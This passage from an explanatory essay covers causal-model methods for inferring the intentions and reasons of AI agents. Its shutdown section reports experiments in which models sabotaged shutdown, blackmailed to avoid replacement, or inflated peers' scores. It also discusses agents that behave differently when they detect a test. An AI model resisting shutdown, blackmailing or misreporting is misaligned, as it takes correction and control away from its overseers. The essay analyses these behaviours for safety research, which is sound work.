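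Ward and colleagues consider placing a coin directly in front of the agent, so that it gets the coin without going to the end of the level. The standard agent goes there anyway, so it did not intend to get the coin. More precisely, getting the coin was not enough on its own to explain its policy. Ward and colleagues say that checking every combination of outcomes would be infeasible.

More varied training produces a different agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins wherever they were. This agent stops heading for the end when it finds a nearer coin, so by the behavioural definition it does intend to get the coin. Both agents had the same reward during training and would have looked much the same to anyone watching them then.

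CoinRun is unusually clear because the standard agent kept its skills and used them to go somewhere else. Often, an agent that fails to reach a goal in a new place may want to reach it but not know how. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward in the southern part of a room and then moved the reward. The agent collected it with probability 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. These figures are consistent with an agent that wants the reward but has only partly learned to find it in unfamiliar places, so they don't support a simple yes or no on whether it intended to get the reward.

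### GPT-4 and the refused translation

Ward and colleagues also ran some demonstrations with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They treated each prompt as a description of a situation, added a sentence stating that some outcome was guaranteed, and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed.

In one prompt, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

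Another prompt instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first. When the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting at bananas. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then "banana".

The last demonstration gave an implausible result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. The user then repeated the request but added, "I already know how to make C-4." This secured the outcome that the user knows how to make the explosive, and GPT-4 refused to translate. Because its behaviour changed, the definition implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives, even though it stopped helping as soon as the user mentioned them.

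Ward and colleagues consider two readings. On the first, GPT-4 did not recognise what the instructions were for until the added sentence named C-4. It was then like Louis, who did not know whom he was running over, and the verdict is wrong. On the second, GPT-4 knew all along, but the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case it may have intended to instruct the user after all.

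A further prompt could test whether the name alone caused the refusal. The user could say that the instructions are for C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused this request too, the refusal would not be evidence that it had wanted to teach anyone. We still could not tell which of the two readings is correct, since naming the explosive leads to a refusal under both. The ambulance example needs a similar check, because a user who has called an ambulance may also have spoken to someone medically trained. Ward and colleagues present single exchanges and note that replies can depend on small details of a prompt, so these examples illustrate a method more than they measure GPT-4.

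### Heaters and cigarettes

Ward and colleagues guarantee that an aim is met and see whether the agent still acts. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, proposes preventing an effect instead, which he calls "interference". Suppose sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. Sport also wins some people medals. These effects occur together, so knowing that sport causes them does not tell us which ones people intend. If we banned some athletes from competitions and they trained as much as before, winning medals was probably not their aim.

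Effects along a single causal chain are harder to separate. Preventing people from losing weight would also prevent them from getting fit, so it could not show which of the two they wanted. Compagno suggests a protein-free diet, which would let people lose weight but stop them getting fit. If they carry on with sport, fitness was not their aim. He also suggests making people smoke, to test whether they do sport in order to live longer. But smoking would presumably make them less fit too, so people who gave up sport might have wanted either fitness or a longer life.

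In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) formalize this idea with two copies of the same causal system. The first describes what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the second describes what happens when the agent acts. The unmodelled influences are the same in both. An "intentional intervention", written do⋆(X⋆ = f(y)), sets X⋆, the variable the agent acts on in the second copy, as a function of y, the value of the agent's goal variable in the first. The model has no variable for the intention itself, which fits Anscombe's view that intentions are not causes.

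Compagno and Zennaro's first example is a room whose temperature depends on the weather and on a heater. In the observer's graph, nothing connects the weather to the heater. Yet the heater is on during three days of bad weather and off on a day of good weather, and the room is warm every time. An agent who turns the heater on whenever the room would otherwise be cold would explain why the heater depends on the weather. They simulated 10,000 observations of such an agent and detected the dependence with a standard statistical test.

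The simulated agent turns the heater on if the room would have been cold without its action, and off if the room would have been warm. In the simulation, the heater also comes on at random without any agent. If it would have come on during bad weather, the room would have been warm, so the agent turns the heater off and the room ends up cold. This happens on half of the days with bad weather. Compagno and Zennaro do not require agents to be rational, so this strange behavior does not undermine their proofs, but it shows that their test detects actions that depend on the temperature, which need not help keep the room warm.

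In their second example, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, argued that someone who smokes for pleasure would stop if cigarettes gave no pleasure, but would carry on if they became harmless. The 2026 simulation follows this pattern. By its equations, the agent smokes on about 60% of occasions, and continues at the same rate when the experimenter fixes lung damage at zero. When the experimenter fixes pleasure at zero, the agent never smokes.

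Compagno and Zennaro prove three main results. Their two-copy models never contain a causal loop. If an agent acts on one of several independent causes of the variable it cares about, as with the heater, the observer can detect this from an unexpected dependence between the causes. If an action has separate effects, as smoking does, the observer can find which one the action depends on by intervening on each.

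These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent must know the true causal graph and act before the unmodelled influences have time to change, as when someone turns on a heater before the weather improves. The observer also needs a correct graph, with no hidden common causes. The formal results concern one action and one goal. For larger systems, Compagno and Zennaro suggest testing every combination of effects, which they admit would not scale.

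Compagno and Zennaro accept that the link between weather and heater could mean either that an agent is at work or that the observer's causal graph lacks an arrow. For example, someone may have wired the heater to a sensor outside the window. The observer could test this by warming the room with a stove during bad weather. A person who turns the heater on against the cold would leave it off, but a heater wired to the outdoor sensor would come on anyway. A thermostat inside the room would also leave the heater off, so this test cannot distinguish it from a person. Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on how one defines an agent, not on the data.

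The reverse mistake, missing an agent that is there, is also possible. An agent that sets the heater at random creates no dependence to find, though it may change how often the heater is on. An agent that always does what the system would have done anyway has no detectable effect. Compagno and Zennaro compare this to a person who lowers an arm at exactly the speed it would have fallen.

### Did the models want to survive?

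In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. The models were working through a series of mathematics problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Possible explanations were that the models wanted to go on existing or that they wanted to finish the problems.

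Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment later that year, mainly with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems and then submit all its answers. With its third problem came the message that its next request would shut it down. The team counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately, so even looking around the file system first counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times:

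| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last row is the closest to the charger test. In the original version, a shutdown stopped the model from running and from finishing its work. Once the model had submitted its answers, a shutdown would only have stopped it from running, and it never resisted. The team used the original, less clear instructions here, so clearer wording cannot explain the result. o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied in all 500 runs each. If the models had resisted mainly to survive, they should have kept resisting.

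The two rows with clearer instructions are weaker evidence about a survival motive, because they add a strong reason to comply. A model might prefer to keep running and still obey an explicit order. The new wording also told Gemini to continue making requests, because it had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. The team's strict measure counted that as a failure, so some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may come from better instructions about how to comply.

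With zero failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that version is probably below about 0.3%, but the rate could be different in other settings. The DeepMind team said the experiment was too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival, and did not claim to have ruled one out. Palisade Research had published its own follow-up, in which clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own.

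Critics replied that the distinction was little reassurance, because a model that is shut down cannot finish its task, so almost any task gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. A model that inferred this anew for each task would resist shutdown in many situations, even without a lasting goal of survival. One member of the DeepMind team answered that a model that takes its goals from its instructions is much easier to control than one with a goal of its own, because people can add an instruction that gives shutdown priority. The two sides mostly agreed on why the models in this experiment acted as they did, but disagreed about how dangerous that was.

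The critics also cited a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which most models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, even when they had no explicit goal and the new model would have the same aims. The models had no assigned task to protect, so the explanation that a model acts to finish its work does not easily apply here. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the scenario.

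Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* highlights reports of models protecting other models from shutdown, for example by inflating their scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism, often without any explicit incentive. The paper offers a way to classify these findings but no new test of what causes them. Protecting another model does not obviously help a model keep running or finish its own task, so an observer who considers only those two goals may miss the actual reason.

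### When the agent recognises the test

Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. The DeepMind team used a language model to classify this reasoning and checked a sample by hand. When Gemini had no instruction about shutdown, the possibility came up in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply. When it was instructed to allow a shutdown, the figure was 89%.

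Gemini failed to comply in about 930 of 1,000 runs without the instruction and in about 160 with it. The number of failures in which it suspected a puzzle therefore fell from about 307 to about 142, even though their share of all failures rose. The share rose because the instruction removed most of the other failures, leaving mainly runs in which Gemini thought it might be meant to find a way round the shutdown. Because these percentages cover only failures, one would also need to know how often Gemini was suspicious when it complied to find out whether suspicion made it resist.

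If a model thinks a shutdown is part of a game, it does not think its existence is at stake, so whether it resists or complies is poor evidence of whether it wants to survive. Likewise, threatening to replace Gemini with a newer model made the test of self-preservation stronger only if Gemini believed the threat.

An observer can test an agent's reason by changing one circumstance, such as where the charger is. If the agent recognises the test, its beliefs about who is watching and what they want to see also change. Either change can alter the agent's action.

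Suppose inspectors wearing badges penalised the hospital robot during training for making noise near sleeping patients. It learned to act like the quiet-only robot whenever it detects a badge, and otherwise it cares only about the charger. An observer wearing a badge now moves the charger to the short corridor. If the robot always notices the badge, it takes the long corridor with probability 0.8, as a quiet-only robot would, and the observer's probabilities stay at 0.5. If it notices the badge half the time, it takes the long corridor with probability 0.45, and one long trip raises the observer's probability that the robot is quiet-only to 0.64. An observer who had not thought of the badge would have raised it to 0.89.

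Wearing the badge on some afternoons and not on others could expose this robot, whereas moving the charger again would not. The charger would stay where it is, and each time the patients would be asleep and the battery full. A robot that cares only about the charger would normally take the short corridor under these conditions. If this robot takes the long one only when it can see a badge, the observer has learned that being watched affects its route.

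Language models rarely get a sign as plain as a badge, and an experimenter may not know which detail made a situation look artificial. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a one-week replication of the shutdown experiments that ends with suggestions for harder versions. The experimenter could make the shutdown look like a system fault, or have the user encourage the model to save its work, as a real user might. Both changes would make the shutdown look less like a puzzle, but encouraging the model to save its work would also give it a new reason to delay the shutdown.

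## Several reasons at once, and reasons that serve other reasons

Changing one circumstance at a time works well when the robot has a single reason for its route. If it has two, the observer may take one away and see no change, because the other is enough to keep the robot in the long corridor.

### Removing one reason at a time

This afternoon the patients were asleep and the battery was low. Suppose the robot is the one for which either reason is enough, with q = 2 and c = 2. It takes the long corridor when Q + C is greater than 1. If the patients had been awake, Q would have been 0 but C would still have been 2, so the robot would still have taken the long corridor. The same is true if the battery had been full. If we ask of each reason whether the robot would have acted differently without it, the answer is no both times, so the robot seems to have had no reason at all. Philosophers call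 this overdetermination.

The robot that needs both reasons has q = 0.8 and c = 0.8. Taking away either one leaves a total of 0.8, so the robot takes the short corridor, and the test correctly shows that each reason made the difference. But an observer who tests only quiet gets the same result as from the quiet-only robot and may conclude that quiet explains the whole trip. Asking whether each reason would have been enough by itself gives the opposite answers, yes to both for the first robot and no to both for the second.

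### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" for cases like these. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) state it in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome all occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, at least if some other variables had kept the values they actually had.
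3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant facts. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing do not together count as a cause.

For the robot that needs both reasons, quiet and the charger are each an actual cause of the route. For the robot with two sufficient reasons, neither is a cause by itself, but each is part of one. The pair is a cause because the robot would have taken the short corridor if it had had neither reason.

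The condition that other variables keep their values is needed for cases with a backup cause. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would still have broken. But if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause.

A robot can have a backup reason in the same way. Suppose its planning routine checks the battery first, finds it low, and chooses the long corridor to reach the charger without looking up whether any patients are asleep. If the battery had been full, the routine would have looked up the patients and chosen the long corridor to avoid waking them. But if we hold fixed that it never looked them up, a full battery would have led it to choose the short corridor. So reaching the charger is an actual cause of this trip,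 and keeping quiet is not part of any actual cause.

This robot follows the same policy as one that always adds both reasons together. An observer whose model goes straight from Q and C to L would name Q and C together as the cause for both robots. To get the right answer for the robot with a backup, the observer needs a variable for whether the routine looked up the patients, and a way to find out its value.

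### Which outcomes an agent intends

An analysis of actual causation identifies which facts produced the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use similar ideas to define which outcomes the agent was trying to affect. They describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to different causal models and circumstances, and by the utility it assigns to each way the world could turn out. A first attempt at a definition would be that an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome.

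Their counterexample is a man who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. If he values only Rufus's death, the first attempted definition works, because he would still plant the bomb if Sibella were safe from it, but not if Rufus were. But if he gains 50 units of utility from each death, he would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella if Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were going to die anyway. So that definition implies that he intends neither death.

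The solution is to look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make some other action at least as good for the agent, where no smaller set would do so. The agent intends to affect every outcome in such a set. Here the set contains both deaths. If the man wanted only Rufus dead, Sibella's death would not be in the set, because guaranteeing Rufus's death would be enough.

The table applies both definitions to three robots on this afternoon's trip. The third has q = 2 and c = 0.9.

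| Robot | Without quiet | Without the charger | Actual cause of the route | What it intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reason is enough | long | long | quiet and charger together | quiet and charging |
| Both reasons needed | short | short | quiet; also the charger | quiet and charging |
| Quiet is enough, charger is not | short | long | quiet | quiet |

For the first robot, the long corridor is worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Guaranteeing either quiet or a charge alone in the short corridor would make that corridor worth 2. Guaranteeing both would make it worth 4, so the minimal set contains both outcomes.

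The third robot shows a problem with requiring minimal sets. Its planning routine added 0.9 for the charger when it summed the considerations in favour of the long corridor. Yet both definitions leave the charger out, because quiet alone was enough for the robot to choose that route and the charger alone was not. That is reasonable if the question is what made the difference. But if a motivating reason is any consideration the robot counted in favour of its route, the charger was one, and these definitions miss it.

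The answer also depends on which alternatives we compare the chosen action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who can support 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs him 1, so he picks the first programme, for a net value of 8 rather than 6. If 5 schools were guaranteed anyway, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch. The schools therefore form a minimal set on their own, and he seems not to intend to help the clinics. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he would give it up only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so he intends to help both.

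Comparing an action only with doing nothing can also hide a reason. In another of their examples, someone can either save George or save two other people and ruin a nice pair of shoes, and they save George. Compared with doing nothing, they intend only to save George. Compared with saving the other two, they also intend to keep their shoes clean. An observer of the robot therefore has to say what they are comparing its route with. Quiet may explain why the robot took the long corridor instead of the short one, but not why it left the pharmacy.

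Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens because the thought of letting go unnerves him. In their view, he had no other action available at that moment, and an agent with only one possible action does not intend it. This gives the right verdict, but the person building the model has to decide that the climber had no choice, since that does not follow from the definition.

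### Several outcomes and several settings

Ward and colleagues also use the minimal set, and illustrate it with Alice, who gives to charity. She wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. No one of these benefits alone would be enough to make her donate. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Under their definition, she intends all three benefits but does not intend to join the mailing list.

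A numerical example shows why the set is needed. Suppose Alice's donation costs her 5 and brings three benefits worth 4 each, so donating is worth 7 to her. She would still donate if she could get one of the benefits without donating, since that is worth only 4, but not if she could get two, which are worth 8. Each pair of benefits is therefore a minimal set, and every benefit belongs to some pair. Adding the newsletter to a pair changes nothing, so it never belongs to a minimal set. If each benefit were worth only 2, donating would be worth 1, and guaranteeing any single benefit would be enough to stop her from donating. Removing one reason at a time fails here only when the remaining reasons are enough to make her donate.

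Ward and colleagues also allow intentions to differ between settings, where a setting is one combination of values for the unmodelled influences. For example, the recommender system does not intend the viewer to watch in settings where the viewer falls asleep. The test in the full definition is therefore whether another policy would be at least as good if a set of outcomes were guaranteed in a set of settings, and neither set may contain anything unnecessary. Strictly, each outcome has its own set of settings. Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention, because the causal model and the utilities are the agent's own. They prove that if an agent intends an outcome in this sense, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model, so an agent cannot intend something it believes it cannot affect.

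Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account lacks this guarantee. They distinguish intending to affect a variable from intending a particular result. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. They require the intended result to be the best of those that might follow from the action. Ward and colleagues object that the best result may be one the agent cannot influence, and that an agent may act for the sake of a result that is merely good.

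Suppose the robot cares only about charging, and the long corridor gives it a full charge worth 4 on half its trips and a nearly full charge worth 3 on the rest. By the earlier definition, it intends only the full charge. By the newer one, it intends both, because the long corridor is worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 on average, and guaranteeing just the full charges would make the short corridor worth only 2. But if the smaller charge were worth 1, the long corridor would be worth 1.5, so guaranteeing the full charges would be enough, and the robot would not intend the smaller charge by the newer definition either. The second objection therefore still applies in some cases to the definition meant to answer it.

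Halpern returned to the subject with Meir Friedenberg in *Intents in Actions* (2025), a paper for a conference on AI and law. Compagno and Zennaro assume in their own model that the agent knows the true causal graph. They cite Halpern and Friedenberg's work on accounting for what an agent knows and believes, which they think will matter for complex systems and for those whose workings are open to dispute.

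### How likely is it that the charger made the difference?

All these definitions assume that someone knows the robot's weights or can work out what it would have done. An observer who has only the results of trials needs a different approach. Suppose the observer runs many trials in which the robot's battery is low, and randomly decides before each one whether the long corridor has a charger. The robot always knows whether the charger is there. The patients are asleep in some trials and awake in others, but the observer has not yet recorded which. The robot takes the long corridor in 90% of the trials with a charger and 60% of those without.

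Now take one trial in which the charger was there and the robot went the long way. The probability of necessity, or PN, is the probability that it would not have done so without the charger:

PN = P(short if there had been no charger | charger present, robot went long)

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much such data can say about this number. If p₁ is the frequency of long trips with the charger and p₀ the frequency without it, then:

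max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

For the robot, the lower bound is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or 1/3. The upper bound is 0.4 / 0.9, or 4/9.

To see where the gap comes from, imagine that the unmodelled influences on each trial settle in advance what the robot would do with a charger and what it would do without one. There are four possibilities. Here are two ways in which 100 trials could divide among them:

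| What the robot would do | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| Long with or without a charger | 60 | 50 |
| Long only with a charger | 30 | 40 |
| Long only without a charger | 0 | 10 |
| Short with or without a charger | 10 | 0 |

In both columns, the robot would make 90 long trips with a charger and 60 without. Of the 90 long trips with a charger, 30 in the first column and 40 in the second would not have been long without it. Every other division that fits the data gives a number from 30 to 40.

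More trials would not close the gap, because each trial shows only one of the robot's two possible responses. As with the two coin-tossing robots, perfect experiments measure p₁ and p₀ exactly but do not show how often the two responses go together.

We can find PN exactly if we assume that the charger never deters the robot from taking the long corridor, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The third row must then be 0, and PN is exactly 1/3. The assumption could fail even for a charger, because other robots may want to charge too, and a queue could make the long corridor the worse route on some trips.

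Even the upper bound on PN is below one half, so an inquiry into a late delivery would find that the robot probably would not have taken the short corridor even without the charger. Courts have sometimes assigned legal responsibility for a harm when exposure to its alleged cause more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl show that PN must then be above 0.5, provided nothing else influences both the exposure and the harm. The charger does not meet that threshold, because it multiplies the frequency of long trips by only 1.5.

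The charger can be one of the robot's reasons even when its PN is low. The robot for which either reason is enough always takes the long corridor when the patients are asleep and the battery is low. On those trips the charger's PN is 0, although charging is one of the robot's two reasons. The probability of sufficiency helps here. It is the probability that adding a charger would have changed the route in trials where the charger was absent and the robot went the short way. In the trials above it is between 0.75 and 1, so a charger is often sufficient to change the route when nothing else has already sent the robot the long way.

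### Adding records and recording more

Records from ordinary days can add information the trials lack. Suppose staff put the charger in the long corridor on half of all days, and on those days the robot always went that way. On the other days it went that way 40% of the time. Comparing 100% with 40% suggests the charger was necessary on 60% of the days when it was there. But staff may have chosen days when the patients were likely to be asleep.

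If the trials covered the same mix of days, they show that without a charger the robot would go the long way on 60% of all days. On the half of days when staff kept the charger elsewhere, it went the long way 40% of the time, so without the charger it would have done so on 80% of the remaining days. It actually went the long way on all of those remaining days, so the charger was necessary on exactly 20% of them, a third of the first estimate. Combining the two sources gives this single value without any assumption about whether the charger can deter the robot.

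They also allow a partial check of that assumption. If the charger never deters the robot, then by Tian and Pearl's inequalities the overall frequency of long trips on ordinary days must lie between the 60% and 90% found in the trials. It is 70%, which is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it.

The observer can also record more about each trial. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from such extra measurements. Suppose the patients were asleep in 60% of the original trials, and in those trials the robot always went the long way, with or without a charger. When they were awake, it never went the long way without a charger and did so 75% of the time with one. The overall rates are still 60% without a charger and 90% with one, but there is now no trial in which the charger could have deterred the robot, so PN is exactly 1/3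 overall.

That average combines long trips made while the patients were awake, when the charger was always necessary, with long trips made while they were asleep, when it never was. This afternoon they were asleep, so the robot would have taken the long corridor even without the charger, and an observer who applied the average of 1/3 to this trip would be wrong.

An observer who knows that their causal graph of the influences on the robot is incomplete can still use the bounds from the trials alone, which need no graph. If part of the graph is reliable, the observer can use that too. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses whatever causal structure is available to rule out some combinations of responses, which can narrow the bounds.

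### Instrumental reasons

Sometimes one reason serves another. The robot may want to charge only because it has deliveries to make this evening, in which case charging is an instrumental reason for taking the long corridor. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot must get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee. By their definition it intends each of these steps, because if a step were guaranteed, the robot could leave it out of its plan.

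They also give a test that needs only the arrows of the causal graph. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. For the hospital robot, one such path goes from the route to the battery charge, then to the evening's deliveries, and then to utility. The long corridor also wears down the robot's tyres, but if nothing the robot cares about depends on the tyres, no path leads from the wear to utility, so the robot cannot intend it.

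An agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path of this kind. Ward and colleagues prove that, for any graph with such a path, some choice of functions and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome, but other choices may not. The graph alone can therefore rule out candidate reasons but not confirm them. Ruling them out safely requires a graph with no missing arrows. If worn tyres make the robot late and it cares about being on time, an observer who left out those links would wrongly rule out the tyres as a reason.

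The same two-part condition identifies what Tom Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive when control over an outcome would affect how well the agent can do. An incentive differs from an intention because it concerns what would be useful to an agent that acts optimally, rather than why the agent chose its policy.

Guaranteeing outcomes doesn't show which of them is the final end. The robot would skip the detour if the battery were sure to be charged, and also if the evening's deliveries were sure to get done. To tell whether it wants the charge only for the deliveries, the observer can cancel them and leave the battery low. If the robot still goes to charge, it wants the charge for some other purpose or for its own sake.

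### Deriving one reason from another

An observer who knows some of the reasons in a chain may be able to work out earlier ones. *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment* (Muskalla, 2025) gives rules for this. The rules concern normative reasons, not motivating ones, and are meant to extend the list of reasons that engineers give a machine.

In Muskalla's example, a flood that endangers villagers is a reason to rescue them. A weak dam upstream would cause the flood, so the weakness is a reason to repair the dam. Suppose a state E is a reason for some response. An earlier state C is then a reason for a precautionary action under three conditions:

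- C is an actual cause of E.
- The precaution would prevent E.
- The response to E aims to bring E to an end.

The third condition blocks some absurd results. A car should slow down when children are nearby, but slowing down doesn't make the children leave, so the rule gives the car no reason to keep children away.

Suppose the hospital robot's engineers wrote only one rule about noise: if a patient wakes in distress, call a nurse to settle them. The nurse's visit is meant to end the distress. Driving past the patients' rooms while they sleep would wake someone, and taking the long corridor would prevent that. The robot's plan to drive past is therefore a reason to take the long corridor, although no engineer wrote that reason down.

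This can add quiet to an observer's list of candidates, but it doesn't show that quiet was a reason for the robot's action, because a robot that follows the written rule may never work out what the rule implies. Muskalla presents the conditions as sufficient, so a reason that fails them may still be genuine. So far they apply only to deterministic models, and using them requires the correct causal model.

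### Why the robot has this motive

*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) proposed a formal model in which motives have causes of their own. A later version, *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023), traces an observed result back to the action that caused it, then to the intention behind that action, and then to whatever caused the intention. If another agent's action caused the intention, the procedure can repeat.

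One example is a rescue drone that has to reach a destination and prefers to pass through a particular place on the way. A controller tells the drone about a thunderstorm there and asks it to go through another place instead, which it does. The drone's flight explains why it visited the second place, and the controller's request explains why it intended to.

In the model, news of the storm removes the drone's intention to take its preferred route, but the request is the only cause of its intention to visit the second place. Most people would mention the storm when explaining that visit. The request is the only cause in the model because Rostamigiv and Khan make the simplifying assumption that agents always adopt a goal when another agent asks them to. They also assume that the effects of actions are certain, and that the observer sees every action and knows the order. Their biggest assumption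 here is that a "black-box" module can identify the intention behind each action. An observer of the hospital robot would need to solve that problem before using this method.

A cause of a motive need not be one of the agent's reasons. Suppose a robot wants to keep its battery charged because a dispatcher messaged it to do so. Its reason for taking the long corridor is still access to the charger, unless it also cares about doing what the dispatcher says. Deleting the message from the robot's memory while leaving its goal of charging in place would distinguish these two cases.

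Compagno and Zennaro object to models that give an intention its own variable. In their heater example, adding an intention between temperature and heater creates a causal loop, which ordinary structural causal models do not allow. Letting the earlier temperature influence the later action removes the loop, but then the observer has to record the system at several times. They also object that such models turn the agent into one more mechanism, which removes the distinction between what the system does by itself and what the agent does to it.

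The loop does not arise for the hospital robot, because Q and C depend on ends and beliefs that the robot has before it sets off. The second complaint is weaker here than it would be for a person, since the robot's planning routine is a mechanism, and the observer wants to know how it works.

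## What actions reveal about the agent's own beliefs

The robot may have false beliefs about the hospital, so an observer usually has to infer both its beliefs and its goals from the same trips.

### A strong desire or a strong belief

Suppose the battery is low, the patients are awake, and another robot sometimes uses the charger in the long corridor. The charger is either free or occupied, and our robot cannot tell which before it sets out. It believes with probability b that the charger is free, and a charge is worth c to it. The extra distance still costs 1, so the long corridor is worth b × c − 1 on average and the short one is worth 0. Three quite different robots put the same value on the long corridor:

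| Robot | Belief that the charger is free (b) | Value of a charge (c) | Value of the long corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong belief, weak desire | 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 |
| In between | 0.4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Weak belief, strong desire | 0.2 | 8 | 0.6 |

All three robots take the long corridor. If they are noisily rational with the same β, they also make mistakes equally often. Making the corridor longer does not distinguish them, since each robot stops taking it when the penalty for the extra distance exceeds 1.6. From these trips an observer can learn the product b × c, but not b or c separately.

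The same trade-off exists for any number of states. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each action a by adding up p(s) × u(a, s) over the possible states s, where p(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s and u(a, s) is the action's utility to the agent in that state. If we replace each p(s) with another non-zero probability p′(s) and multiply all the utilities in that state by p(s) / p′(s), every product stays the same, and so does every choice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions. Knowing the planner would not remove this ambiguity, since all three robots plan perfectly.

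The three robots would behave differently from one another if a screen in the pharmacy showed whether the charger was free. When it is free, each robot should take the long corridor as long as the penalty for the extra distance is less than c. The observer can raise that penalty until the robot stops taking that corridor, which reveals c, and then work out b from the earlier trips. But this works only if the robot reads and trusts the screen, so the observer has to assume something about the robot's beliefs in order to measure them.

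### Causal beliefs without a known utility

An agent's choices can reveal some of its causal beliefs even to an observer who does not know what it wants. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) consider a decision maker who can rank any two interventions on a set of variables, including conditional ones such as "if a patient is awake, dim the lights, and otherwise do nothing".

They prove that the rankings satisfy five axioms exactly when the decision maker acts as if it maximizes expected utility, using a structural causal model, probabilities for the unmodelled influences and a utility for each outcome. One axiom is a general consistency condition. The other four require that the decision maker is certain of its model's equations, that every variable takes some value after an intervention, that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, and that there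 are no causal loops.

The observer identifies an agent's causal beliefs by checking whether it is indifferent between two options. For example, a robot that wants the patients to sleep could be asked to compare only dimming the lights with dimming them and also putting the patients to sleep by some other means. The robot is indifferent if it believes that dimming the lights will put them to sleep, because the other means would then add nothing, and it prefers the second option if it believes they would stay awake.

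A robot that cares only about charging is indifferent either way, so its answer does not reveal what it believes about lights and sleep. Halpern and Piermont prove that the causal model is unique if and only if, after each intervention, each other variable has exactly one value that makes no difference when added in this way. What an agent cares about therefore limits which of its beliefs an observer can infer from its choices.

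Even when the causal model is unique, the trade-off between belief and desire remains. The theorem fixes the equations, but the utilities may depend on the unmodelled influences. If one of these influences determines whether the charger is free, an observer can still explain the same actions by assuming a higher probability and a lower utility, as with the three robots.

The theorem also requires a complete ranking of interventions, including many that a delivery robot could never carry out. *Causality* (Schenone 2018) presents a related result with different axioms, which hold exactly when a unique causal graph represents the decision maker's preferences. This result also requires preferences over interventions, and the robot's trips reveal only a few of them.

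### Reading beliefs from a known utility

An observer who knows the agent's utility can learn more about its beliefs. In the basic method, which Levine describes, the observer changes the probability of some circumstance until the agent switches to another action, then solves for the beliefs that make the two actions equally good at that point.

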